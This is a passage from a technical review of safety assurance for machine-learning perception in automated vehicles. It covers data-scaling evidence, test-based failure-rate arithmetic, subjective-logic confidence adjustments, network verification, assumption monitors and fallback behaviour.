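*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) reports the same difficulty with real data sets, where functions fitted to small samples diverged from the true curve in different ways. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) usually got better estimates by joining two power laws, which lets the curve bend. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reviews cases in which more data does not help.

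The largest published test for driving comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to 500 million parameters on up to 50 million driving examples to locate objects in three dimensions using lidar, radar and cameras. More data lowered the error of every network, but the gains shrank, and the team did not find the strong log-linear trend often reported for language models. They attribute this to repetitive driving data and to the quality of the labels, most of which another model generated, but leave both explanations to further research.

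Their other results suggest that network size and label quality can limit performance, not only the amount of data. After the same pre-training, networks with 25, 96 and 483 million parameters scored 46, 67 and 75 for pedestrians on a public benchmark. For the middle-sized network, pre-training on the 50 million examples added 4.7 points to the overall score, and a further stage on 600,000 examples labelled by people added another 4.2. A supplier whose learning curve has flattened may therefore gain more from a larger network or better labels than from another year of recording data.

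### What a published result supports

To assume that machine learning can reach the required performance is to claim that a model with that performance can exist, so one good example can establish it. If a published detector of the chosen type already meets the contract's performance requirements under the contract's assumptions, the supplier has strong evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* accepts well-documented benchmarks for similar tasks as evidence that a technology is inherently sufficient.

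Benchmarks rarely measure what the contract specifies. The 3% miss rate for visible pedestrians on KITTI is below SMIRK's 7% limit, but visible pedestrians in that study were on average 13 metres away, and SMIRK has to work at 50 to 80 metres.

A stricter limit on false detections generally means more misses. The CityPersons figures average the miss rate over settings that allow between one false detection per 100 images and one per image. SMIRK allows one per 1,000, although its radar first selects what the network examines. The published figures are therefore too optimistic for a contract with a limit like SMIRK's.

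Feifel and colleagues show how to bring a benchmark closer to the contract. They object that the usual subset of CityPersons can leave out a pedestrian standing right in front of the car. They calculate that an emergency braking system needs 22 metres at 30 km/h, convert this distance to a pedestrian height of about 190 pixels, and separately score clearly visible people at least that tall. A supplier could rescore existing detectors in this way for its own X1 before training anything.

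Even with a perfect match on the benchmark, the relevant potential is that of the network that will run in the car. A network with 483 million parameters may be too slow or too large for the car's computer. Li and colleagues used their largest model to teach the 25-million-parameter one, which raised the small model's overall score by 4.7% compared with training on human labels alone.

### What would refute the assumption?

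A failed pilot model does not refute the assumption, because the supplier can always blame the data, the settings or the size of the network. The supplier could do this after any number of failures unless it and the manufacturer agree in advance on a stopping rule. For example, they could agree to abandon the 7% limit if three different types of network, each trained on 100,000 images, all level off above 9%.

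An argument about the input can be more decisive. If two scenes produce the same image but need different answers, no network can meet a requirement that allows no errors. If the share of such scenes in use is known, it also sets a minimum error rate. Zhang and colleagues' failure analysis can help with less extreme cases. They sorted 148 misses by hand and found that small and partly hidden people were the main difficulty. Poor contrast and blur did not explain why small people were missed, so they concluded that the cause was the number of pixels. A higher-resolution camera could help there, but more images from the old camera might not. They suspected that people seen from the side were hard to find because the training set contained too few of them, which more data could fix.

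The requirements may also conflict. A method may be able to produce one detector that misses few people and another that stays stable under small changes to the image, but none that does both. The wheeled robot's traffic-sign detector, for example, lost accuracy after adversarial training that was meant to make it more robust. This result does not prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict, since another architecture or more data might achieve both. But because conflicts are possible, the evidence has to show that a single pilot model meets all the requirements, rather than a different model meeting each one.

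### An easier case: listening to the tyres

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (2021), Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche argue for the potential of a much simpler component. It is a classifier that uses microphones in the wheel housings to decide whether the road is dry, and the chassis control adapts to its output. Earlier versions had little influence on safety because the control system limited how far it relied on them. To get more benefit from the classifier, the engineers considered loosening those limits, which gave it its own safety requirement that it must not classify the road as dry when it is not. The requirement has integrity level ASIL B, the second lowest of four in the automotive standard.

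The classifier turns each sound into a list of features and compares it with a prototype, a typical example of a dry road learned in training. It outputs "dry" if the distance to the prototype is below a threshold and "not dry" otherwise. A polynomial adjusts the prototype to the current driving situation.

This design makes the potential easier to argue for. Experts could check that the prototypes matched known properties of the sounds. The classifier also responds gradually to changes because, by the triangle inequality, moving a sound's features by some amount changes its distance to a fixed prototype by at most that amount. If a wet-road sound lies 5 units outside the threshold, no disturbance smaller than 5 units can change the answer to "dry". Burton and colleagues could therefore study factors such as tread depth with far fewer road tests. A deep network gives no such simple assurance,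 because a tiny change in its input can sometimes change its output completely.

The most important difference is that the tyre classifier has a safe default and a pedestrian detector does not. A classifier that always output "not dry" would never violate the safety requirement, so an implementation certainly exists, although the car would drive more cautiously than necessary. Engineers can tighten the threshold until wrong "dry" outputs are rare enough and then check whether the classifier is still useful. A pedestrian detector that never reported anyone would let the car hit people, and one that reported people everywhere would make it brake for no reason in moving traffic.

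The classifier's simplicity also limited it. It had only one prototype for dry roads, so it generalised poorly to new types of surface, and Burton and colleagues noticed a trade-off between safety and performance. In some situations the polynomial moved the dry prototype towards the sounds of roads that were not dry. They judged the method generally suitable, but relied on the training data and test results to address its known weaknesses. They also left open what failure rate the classifier should have to demonstrate. The argument for potential was therefore mostly qualitative, even in this favourable case.

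### When the potential falls short

If the evidence suggests that no obtainable detector will meet the contract, the manufacturer can relax the guarantee. Suppose the pilot models find people reliably at 30 metres but not at the required 50. With the braking figures used earlier, the car's top speed would have to fall from about 78 to 58 km/h. Because the new guarantee is weaker, the new contract does not refine the old one, and the manufacturer has to check the rest of the car against the new contract. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* also suggests changing the task so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. The detector then no longer needs to recognise pedestrians, although the planner may still need this information because a pedestrian, unlike a bin, can step into the road.

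The manufacturer can instead narrow the operational design domain (ODD). If we apply the KITTI miss rates and count everyone who is not largely hidden as visible, the detector misses less than 7% of people overall as long as no more than one in six is largely hidden. Excluding streets lined with parked cars might achieve that. But the detector would still miss 27% of the largely hidden people who remain, so it would not satisfy a contract that sets a minimum performance for each situation.

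Adding sensors changes the input, so it can lower even the irreducible error. The gain depends on what the new sensor detects that the old one does not. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding cameras to lidar raised the overall score only from 74.9 to 75.7, and adding a detailed map raised it to 76.1. Lidar mounted beside the camera would not reveal the woman behind the van either, but a sensor on a lamp post across the street might.

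## What evidence can show that the guarantee holds?

Once developers have trained a detector, they can test it instead of arguing about what machine learning could achieve. The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a detector with failure rate p would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to

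n ≈ 3/p.

A claim of at most one miss in 10,000 pedestrians therefore needs about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss.

The same rule applies to whole cars. For a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, the cars must cover about 11.6 million km without a collision. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 km a day would need more than a year. Cars that are twice as safe as the target requires would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a collision. The manufacturer can plan a test that allows one collision, but the distance then rises to about 18.3 million km.

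### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula applies only to independent trials, and video frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If each pedestrian appears in 100 of them, the frames show only 300 people. Detecting all 300 supports a miss rate below 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent detections would support.

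The trials must also match the mix of conditions in actual use, unless testers measure each situation separately and weight the results by how often it occurs in use. Collision-free kilometres on dry motorways are weak evidence about wet city streets.

Finally, the model must stay the same throughout. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every month, each version covers only about 900,000 km with the fleet above. If no collision occurs, that distance supports a claim of one collision per 300,000 km. To carry evidence over from older versions, developers need a separate argument that the new version is at least as safe.

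Testing the detector on recorded images is much faster than driving, but it measures something different. The contract concerns P(G | A), the probability that the detector meets its guarantee when the assumption holds on the road. A test gives a score on a sample S. Burton and colleagues, in their 2019 work on confidence arguments, write the missing step as an implication:

E(S) > measurement target ⇒ P(G | A) > required performance.

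Here E is whatever the developers measure, such as the share of tests passed or the detector's resistance to small changes in the image. The test does not prove the implication, so the developers have to argue for it.

### Six places where the argument needs support

An assurance claim point marks a step in an assurance case that needs its own argument for trusting it. Burton and colleagues mark six, ACP1 to ACP6. The table adds an example of each for a pedestrian detector.

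| Point | What the developers must argue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | The assumptions about the operational design domain and the interfaces are valid | The camera delivers the resolution that the contract assumes |
| ACP2 | The performance required of the detector is enough for the whole system to be safe | Finding people at 50 metres leaves enough room to brake |
| ACP3 | The training process, type of model and settings lead to a function that meets its requirements | The network can recognise people who are 30 pixels tall |
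| ACP4 | The training data are sufficient | They include wheelchair users and unlit streets |
| ACP5 | The test data are sufficient | They cover the same streets in realistic proportions |
| ACP6 | The results from the test data are sufficient to support the claim | The miss rate in the tests predicts the miss rate on the road |

ACP1 and ACP2 depend on the rest of the car, so the detector's supplier cannot settle them alone.

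For ACP5, Burton and colleagues ask developers to show that the sample can reveal faults and that it represents the conditions of use. One sample rarely does both well. A sample of ordinary traffic gives a fair estimate of the failure rate but contains few hard cases. Testers can find hard cases by searching for inputs that satisfy A and violate G, but the failure rate among those inputs doesn't estimate the rate on the road. It makes sense to keep two test sets and estimate the failure rate only from the ordinary one.

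ACP6 requires evidence that the measured value correlates with performance under the contract. It also requires an argument that the results extend to the whole input domain, including failures whose triggering conditions nobody has discovered. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a test set can include an unknown triggering condition only by chance.

Burton and colleagues assess how well ordinary test sets support these claims. Failures on realistic images point directly to weaknesses in the network. But test data are likely to share the biases of the training data, and the size of the test set limits how low a failure rate it can support. An overall score can also hide a systematic fault.

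They looked for such a fault in a small network, SqueezeNet, trained on the CityPersons street images. They examined the network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly it responds to some pattern at each position in the image. They picked out maps that responded to the lower half of the body, then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten maps they list were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before the legs were covered and for 5% to 25% afterward.

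The result shows that parts of the network depend on visible legs, which a pass rate would not reveal. It gives developers a reason to test the detector separately on people standing behind prams and parked cars. It is weaker evidence that the detector is unsafe. The researchers had selected these maps because they responded to legs, so a drop was likely, and they do not report how many more people the network missed. Other maps may have compensated for the loss.

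### From a cause to a crash

To decide which tests matter, developers need to know how a weakness in the detector could lead to an accident. Burton's 2022 causal model describes this path. A cause during development leaves an insufficiency in the machine-learning model. In operation, a triggering condition turns this insufficiency into a wrong output, called an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure if the post-processing, which checks and corrects the machine-learning model's output, does not compensate for it.

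A network that rarely recognises wheelchair users might do so because the labelling instructions do not mention wheelchairs. When it misses a wheelchair user crossing the road, the miss becomes a failure only if the radar also fails to prompt the car to brake.

How an error affects the safety argument depends on its cause. If the network is too small, a good test set will reveal the errors. If wheelchair users are missing from the data, they are probably missing from the test set too, and the measured recall will be too high. If the specification leaves them out, as with the child on the sledge, a larger test set will not correct the measurement. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes the same dependence as three layers. Claims about the model depend on the quality of the data, and claims about the data depend on how well the specification describes the inputs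 and the task.

Burton names under-specification as a cause of errors and says it is essential to argue that the requirements have no significant gaps. He does not develop that argument, though, so the model covers testing a given specification more fully than finding what it omits.

Burton divides the evidence into four categories. Developers can measure the failure rate directly, examine particular insufficiencies (for example, by checking whether errors cluster), or measure how well the system catches errors during operation. The fourth category covers design-time measures, such as a more balanced training set or a different type of network. Each measurement has its own target, and developers infer from all of them together that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls the gap in that inference a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible.

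Evidence about error correction has to distinguish between types of error. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people, 1.5% because detections flicker from frame to frame and 0.5% because something partly hides the person. Tracking software catches 95% of the misses due to flicker but only 10% of those due to partial hiding, so about 0.5% of people remain undetected. A team that measured the software only on flicker and applied the 95% to every miss would expect 0.1%, a fifth of the true figure.

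### When 99.5% becomes 98.75%

Some researchers try to calculate how much such doubts should lower a test result. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) express the properties of a learned component and the evidence for them as subjective opinions, then combine these to judge how much confidence the evidence justifies. Suppose a detector must reach 98% recall. It passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels finds 3 wrong, and the developers put the representativeness of the test data at 99.5%. One way of combining these figures lowers the expected recall to 98.75%, and the lower end of its 95% range falls below the 98% target.

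The size of the test set accounts for almost none of the reduction, because with 40,000 results the 95% range extends less than 0.1 percentage points on either side of the measured recall. The other two adjustments concern whether those results can be accepted as reported.

For the labels, developers can use an operation called trust discounting, which Herd and Burton apply to test results. If b and d are the belief and disbelief from the tests, and t is the belief that the labels are right, the new values are

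b′ = t·b, d′ = t·d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′.

Evidence that rests on doubtful labels thus adds uncertainty instead of counting as extra failures. In this example, t is 997/1,002, or 0.995, because the formula for opinions adds 2 to the number of observations. The uncertainty u rises from 0.00005 to 0.005. An opinion based on only about 400 tests would be equally uncertain, so the label check has reduced the weight of the evidence a hundredfold. Checking more labels would reduce u far more than running more tests.

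The representativeness figure accounts for real use that the test data do not reflect. If developers require both that the detector succeeds on data like the test data and that the test data represent its real use, they can multiply the two probabilities. The table shows the result after each step, with a base rate of 0.5.

| Evidence considered | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% range |
|---|---|---|
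| 40,000 tests | 99.50% | 99.43% |
| Tests and label check | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Tests, label check and representativeness | 98.75% | 97.7% |

The expected value still meets the requirement, but the lower bound does not. Someone who looked only at the measured recall would have seen a margin of 1.5 percentage points and approved the detector.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) makes a similar allowance with less calculation. In the paper, a cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts alone give an uncertainty of 0.0008. The paper adds more uncertainty because the researchers could not be sure of the data set's quality, which counts of hits and misses cannot measure.

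### Can the confidence figure mislead?

The adjusted recall depends on choices that the test data do not determine, even though it looks as precise as the measured recall. If the developers also treated the missing 0.5% of representativeness as uncertainty and applied the discounting formula to it, the expected recall would be 99.0% instead of 98.75%.

A direct worst-case calculation is also cautious and uses the same evidence, but it reaches the opposite result and supports release. Three wrong labels in 1,000 are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.88%. If every one of those errors hides a miss, they add about 350 misses to the 200 and lower the recall to 98.6%. If the detector also fails in all of the 0.5% of use that the data do not represent, the recall is 98.1%. Sampling error in the 40,000 tests lowers it by less than another 0.1 percentage points,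 so the detector just passes.

The representativeness figure is the hardest input to justify. Herd and Burton suggest measuring coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions that appear in the data. Their example list includes time of day, haze, rain and the state of the road, and has 960 combinations. A data set with at least one image of each of 955 combinations has 99.5% coverage. This is not the probability that the test results apply on the road. The five missing combinations could make up 5% of driving, and a single image of each of the others would be poor evidence that the detector works in those conditions.

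Their case study shows how much such inputs matter. They trained a network to recognise traffic signs, and it found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. After allowing for the number of tests and the calibration of the network's confidence scores, they recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. The lower bound falls to 91% with coverage of 99%, and to 70% with coverage of 90%.

Several steps in that calculation are questionable. The network missed 10 signs whatever scores it gave them, so poor calibration does not make that count wrong. The calibration measure also includes the errors on those same 10 signs, so the calculation partly counts them twice. The recommended 94% is the bottom of a range whose expected value is still about 97.6%. Herd and Burton call their ranges 95% intervals, but the endpoints match 99% intervals. Before the adjustment for calibration, a 95% interval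 would start at about 96.2%, not the 95.6% they give.

They acknowledge that further empirical work must check how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had raised this objection in a 2017 review of techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. They found that proponents usually offered an example in which their technique gave a plausible answer, and showed that the techniques could give implausible answers in other cases. A fair test would compare confidence figures calculated before release with the failure rates of the same systems in use.

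Herd and Burton describe a method that measures confidence in a claim by counting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If developers have ruled out three of five defeaters, the method gives a confidence of 3/5. This figure is not the probability that the claim is true, and developers could raise it by listing more doubts that are easy to dismiss.

Combining evidence can also produce unjustified confidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) includes an operation that reduces uncertainty as more independent support is added. Two test sets recorded by the same cars and labelled under the same instructions are not independent. If both leave out wheelchair users, adding the second raises the calculated confidence without making the detector any safer for them.

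The chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it supports. Strigini (2023) points out that even a carefully verified demonstration of acceptable safety is sometimes wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that a system misses one person in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the true miss rate is 5%. The expected miss rate is then about 0.06%, six times the figure in the conclusion. Better test results that lowered the concluded rate to one in 100,000 would reduce the expected rate only to about 0.05%.

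The calculation is still useful. It can show developers that checking labels is a better use of their time than running another 10,000 tests, and it requires them to state what they believe about their data. But a manufacturer should not approve or reject a detector because the final figure falls just above or below a threshold, particularly if another reasonable formula would put it on the other side.

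### What a proof about a network can add

Neural-network verification replaces some of the testing with proof. Unlike a pass rate, which allows exceptions, a proof can establish that a network's answer stays the same for every image within a stated distance of a chosen one, for example every image in which no pixel differs by more than 2 brightness levels. This property resembles a small contract, with the permitted changes as its assumption and the unchanged answer as its guarantee.

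A program cannot try all these images, because even a few possible values for each pixel give too many combinations to test. One common method instead calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce. If a part computes 2a − b, with a between 3 and 5 and b between 1 and 2, the result lies between 4 and 9. The program uses the ranges from each layer to calculate those for the next. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" remains above the highest possible score for "background", no permitted change can alter the answer.

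The ranges can be wider than necessary because the method may ignore connections between values. For example, it would allow a − a to be anything from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. A failed proof therefore does not mean that a harmful change exists, but testers can search for one separately. Burton describes a lower and an upper bound on robustness. A proof can supply the lower bound by showing that the answer is stable up to some distance, and an example of failure can supply the upper bound by showing a distance at which it is not.

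Burton and colleagues assessed a 2017 verification method using the same four claims they had applied to test sets. The method was sound within a bounded region, so it could exclude faults there that random testing might miss. But it covered only regions around particular images, and the results depended heavily on which images the analysts chose. Burton and colleagues found no clear way to extend the results to the whole input domain, or to relate the size of the verified region to performance under the contract.

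Faster programs can verify larger networks, but the regions still have to stay small, because a large region contains images that need different answers. If a person's coat differs from the road by 10 brightness levels and every pixel may change by 10 levels, the region includes an image in which the person has disappeared, so a correct detector should not give the same answer throughout. Ordinary camera noise can exceed that limit in single pixels. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 levels, the largest deviation in an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels will be about 25 levels.

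Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of how much the street scene has changed. Moving the same person one pixel to the left changes the pixels along the edge of the coat by the full 10 levels, although the meaning of the scene stays the same. A proof for changes of up to 2 levels does not cover that shift, let alone a different person or a wet road. The proof also does not show that the detector's answer is right, since the detector could give the same wrong answer for every change the proof covers.

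Verification strengthens individual tests but cannot replace a representative sample. Suppose a detector gives the right answer on 9,700 of 10,000 representative images, and a program proves that each of those answers stays the same under every permitted change to the image. Developers can then estimate that the detector is both correct and stable for about 97% of such images. But to support a failure rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent images without a failure, and a proof for each one.

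## What happens when an assumption turns out false?

A contract has the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds", which is logically true whenever A is false. If a pedestrian detector's contract assumes daylight, the detector satisfies it at night even if it misses every pedestrian. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it gives pedestrians no protection. Evidence for P(G | A) doesn't help either, because it applies only when A holds.

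### The other half of the argument

In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) build an assurance argument that also covers the cases outside the contract. It rests on two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the guarantee holds when the assumption does. The resilience claim is that the system still meets its requirements when the assumption fails. The law of total probability combines them:

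P(G) = P(A) · P(G | A) + P(¬A) · P(G | ¬A).

Herd and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises traffic signs for a highway pilot, a function that drives the car on motorways. The pilot has to return control to the driver at construction sites, so the network must not miss a construction sign. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-classification network, on GTSRB, a public collection of traffic-sign images. It recognised 500 construction signs and missed 10.

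The contract assumes that the camera works correctly, with normal noise and in the specified weather. Herd and colleagues had no measurements of how often this is true, so they converted a judgement, "very likely true with high confidence", into a subjective opinion with an expected probability of 0.911. They assumed no knowledge of resilience, which gives an uncertainty of 1 and an expected probability of 0.5.

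They match the four possible outcomes to the four classes of scenario in ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards caused by functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for their figures.

| Scenario class | Assumption | Guarantee | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe | holds | kept | 89.2% |
| Known unsafe | holds | violated | 2.0% |
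| Unknown safe | fails | kept | 4.4% |
| Unknown unsafe | fails | violated | 4.4% |

The match is loose, because "known" in the standard refers to what the developers know about triggering conditions. Developers may know that snow causes problems and exclude it from the contract, so a snowy scene violates an assumption even though the scenario is known. A scene with a wheelchair user at dusk may satisfy every assumption and still trigger a failure that nobody expected.

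The shares are more useful for deciding what to work on next. The two safe classes add up to 93.6%. A network that never missed a sign would raise the total to 95.6%. Evidence that the car responds safely to 90% of assumption failures would instead raise it to 97.2%, without any change to the network.

In the example, the resilience claim is that the car detects a failed assumption and switches the function off. Herd and colleagues word the guarantee as the function not missing construction signs. A network that is off misses all of them, so switching it off cannot satisfy that guarantee. The guarantee has to describe the whole car, for example that the pilot never drives into a construction site without handing over. Both the working network and the fallback can then help to meet it.

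### Where the published 98% comes from

Herd and colleagues report an expected probability of 98% for the top claim, whereas the table gives 93.6%. Their opinion about the claim has a belief of 0.89, a disbelief of 0.018 and an uncertainty of 0.092, and a calculation by hand gives the same values. The difference must come from the base rate, which determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the claim. A base rate of 0.5 gives 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.092 = 0.936, the table's value. An expected probability of 0.98 would require a base rate of about 0.98.

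The paper does not state this base rate, but a formula from Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, produces it. Jøsang, who developed subjective logic, calculates the base rate of a conclusion from the conditional probabilities:

a_G = a_A · P(G | A) + (1 − a_A) · P(G | ¬A).

Here a_A is the base rate of the assumption, 0.5. The tests give P(G | A) = 0.977 + 0.004 · a_G. With no evidence about resilience, P(G | ¬A) is a_G. Solving for a_G gives 500/510, or about 0.98. This value also reproduces the published lower end of the 95% range, 0.896, whereas a_G = 0.5 would put it at about 0.80.

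Where the network's resilience is unknown, the calculation in effect uses its success rate under good conditions. The expected probability therefore stays at 98% whatever the engineers believe about the assumption. If they were certain that the camera was broken, the uncertainty would grow, but the lower end of the range would drop only to about 0.74.

The evidence does not suggest that the network works as well with a broken camera as with a good one. Until someone tests resilience, a manufacturer would do better to count every assumption failure as unsafe, which gives 0.911 × 0.979 = 0.89. Herd and colleagues later used the same operator in CUBICS.

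### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A resilience claim like the one for traffic signs depends on a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. The simplest monitors compare measurements with the limits of the ODD. For example, if the contract assumes at most 10 mm of rain an hour, the monitor can compare the reading from a rain sensor with that limit.

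The alarm has to come before the assumption fails, because the car needs time to respond. If a driver takes 10 seconds to resume control at 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres, and the detector has to keep working over that distance. The manufacturer can allow for this by buying a detector whose guarantee holds in up to 15 mm of rain and setting the alarm to go off at 10 mm.

A rain sensor does not help with wildfire smoke or any other condition missing from the ODD description. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs instead compare each image with the training data. A typical monitor measures the distance between the list of numbers a network computes from the image and the lists it computes from the training images. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which engineers choose using familiar images, for example so that 99% of them fall below it.

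That threshold produces a false alarm for 1% of ordinary images, or 18 a minute at 30 images a second. If the manufacturer wants at most one needless handover in 10 hours of driving, it can accept only about one false alarm per million images. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real ones.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor looks accurate. Suppose a monitor checks once a minute, detects 95% of the minutes when the assumption is false, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. If the assumption is false for one minute in every 1,000, about 91% of the alarms are false. To judge a monitor, the manufacturer therefore needs not only its detection rate but also its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often the assumption fails on the road.

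A monitor for the operational profile has to count situations over time, because a single image can't show a change in how often they occur. For example, the earlier contract allows at most 20% of encounters with people to occur on rainy nights. If the fleet records 230 such encounters in 1,000, the limit is probably broken, because a true share of 20% would produce a count that high only about 1% of the time. A single car that records 23 in 100 could easily be within the limit. This calculation assumes that encounters are independent, which would be false during a week of storms.

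The counts should not come from the detector. Fleet B in the earlier example met 10% of its people in fog, twice the permitted 5%. But the detector found only a quarter of those in fog, so they made up just 4.2% of the people it reported. A monitor that used those reports would wrongly show the fleet to be within its limit.

Monitors for unfamiliar images can have the same weakness if they use numbers from inside the detector. If the detector computes nearly the same numbers for a wheelchair user as for a familiar parked bicycle, the monitor measures only a small distance between the two and raises no alarm. A radar or a separately trained network provides more independent evidence. Two networks trained on the same recordings may share gaps, so engineers should test the monitor on the detector's actual failures rather than assume that the monitor and detector fail independently.

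### Checking the numbers behind a design

Some assumptions are long-run rates that engineers took from a handbook. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose contracts that compare such rates with what happens in operation. Their method addresses the problem of finding which parts of a safety argument a wrong assumption undermines. It is for hardware failures, not machine learning, but the same problem arises with detectors.

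Engineers use a fault tree to rank the components by their effect on safety. For each important component, they calculate the highest failure rate that would keep the whole system within its limit. They record this maximum in a contract, with references to the parts of the fault tree and the assurance case that depend on it. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, engineers use the references to find the parts they need to revisit.

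Jaradat and Punnekkat apply this to a driverless factory vehicle that detects obstacles with two lidar sensors. They calculate a probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ that the vehicle loses obstacle detection, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁷. According to their contract, the control system's failure rate may rise from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

That maximum is valid only if every other rate stays the same. Any one of three faults in the tree can disable obstacle detection. If all three rates rose to just below their maximum values, the total would be about 1.53 × 10⁻⁷, well over the limit, without any component breaking its contract. To prevent this, the engineers would have to divide the available margin among the components.

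The comparison with the limit also mixes units. The calculated probability covers a year of 8,760 hours, but the standard's limit is per hour, so the contract is 8,760 times stricter than it needs to be. The error is on the safe side, but it makes the contract almost impossible to confirm. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have to run continuously for about 100,000 years without a control-system failure to support the stated maximum with 95% confidence, compared with about three and a half years for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

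### Weaker guarantees instead of none

A monitor that only switches a function on or off discards useful information, because a detector's reliability usually declines gradually as rain gets heavier. An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a learned component and attaches an estimated probability of error to each output. It uses test results to sort inputs into groups by factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, and stores a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each group. Under the rule from the previous section, a group with 3,000 error-free tests gets a limit of 0.1%, while a group with 60 gets a limit of 5%.

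The wrapper also estimates the probability that the car is outside the tested conditions. If this probability is 2% and the wrapper counts all such cases as errors, a limit of 0.1% rises to about 2.1%. The planner can respond by slowing down or by giving more weight to the radar. The limits still depend on the mix of inputs within each group, as they did for the situations in the operational profile, and the accuracy of the estimated probability depends on the monitor that produces it.

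A conditional safety certificate contains several guarantees for one system, each with its own conditions. Engineers work out the guarantees before release, and during operation the system selects the strongest one whose conditions hold. The table gives an invented example for a car on a dry road, with speeds based on the earlier braking figures.

| Conditions the car can confirm | Guarantee | Highest permitted speed |
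|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar both work, visibility is good | Finds people at 80 m | 100 km/h |
| Camera works, visibility is good | Finds people at 50 m | 78 km/h |
| Neither of the above | None | The car must reach a safe stop |

The car only has to check yes-or-no conditions, so it needs no new safety analysis on the road. This also helps when machines from different manufacturers connect in the field, such as a tractor and the implement it pulls. Each machine's certificate can list what it needs from the other machine and what it guarantees in return. But a certificate covers only the combinations that engineers prepared, and if a machine evaluates a condition incorrectly, it selects a guarantee that does not apply.

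### What the car falls back on

Detecting a failed assumption protects people only if the car can then do something safe. The highway pilot hands control to its driver, but a driverless car has to reach a safe state on its own. Stopping in a motorway lane in dense fog may be more dangerous than continuing slowly.

The fallback also needs a contract. Pulling over assumes that there is a hard shoulder and that the car can find it. If fog has made the camera unreliable, the manoeuvre can't depend on that camera. Jaradat and Punnekkat assume that a redundant component can take over from the failing one, so a broken contract need not cause total failure. A second identical camera would satisfy this assumption if the first one broke, but not in fog, which would impair both cameras.

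How much resilience the monitor and the fallback add depends on the quality of both. If the monitor detects 95% of assumption failures in time and the fallback then succeeds in 90% of those cases, together they handle about 86% of assumption failures. Improving the monitor to 99% would raise this to 89%, while improving the fallback to 99% instead would raise it to 94%.

### Learning from cars on the road

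Experience after release can strengthen or weaken the original safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses safety performance indicators to account for this experience. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the assurance case. A measurement that crosses the threshold counts as evidence against that claim.

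In the paper's example, a monitor counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby traffic cones. After each window of ten frames, the monitor turns the counts into an opinion and uses it to update the claim about the detector's performance. Windows without violations slowly strengthen the claim. A violation moves belief directly to disbelief, which is a larger penalty than adding one failure to the count. In one simulated drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly.

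Unlike the penalty, the rule for counting successes is not cautious. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never reach the threshold for a failure, so support would keep growing for a claim based on a measured recall of 95.66%. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an hour on a motorway without cones would increase confidence in the car's ability to detect them. Engineers could avoid both problems by leaving out frames without cones and counting cones instead of frames.

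The monitor also needs the cones' true positions, which only the simulator could provide. On the road, engineers have to use indirect signs, such as an object that the radar detects and the camera does not, or a person who disappears from the detections for two frames and then returns. They can also have people label a sample of recordings afterwards, which measures the miss rate more directly but comes too late to protect anyone in the recording.

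The paper suggests that a sustained drop in confidence could prompt developers to collect data and retrain the model. Acting only on a sustained drop avoids retraining after every brief disturbance. The paper also proposes increasing the uncertainty over time when no new evidence arrives.

### When is a new model a safe replacement?

Retraining changes the component and sometimes its contract. If the new contract refines the old one, and the rest of the car relies only on what the old contract states, the manufacturer does not have to check the rest of the car again.

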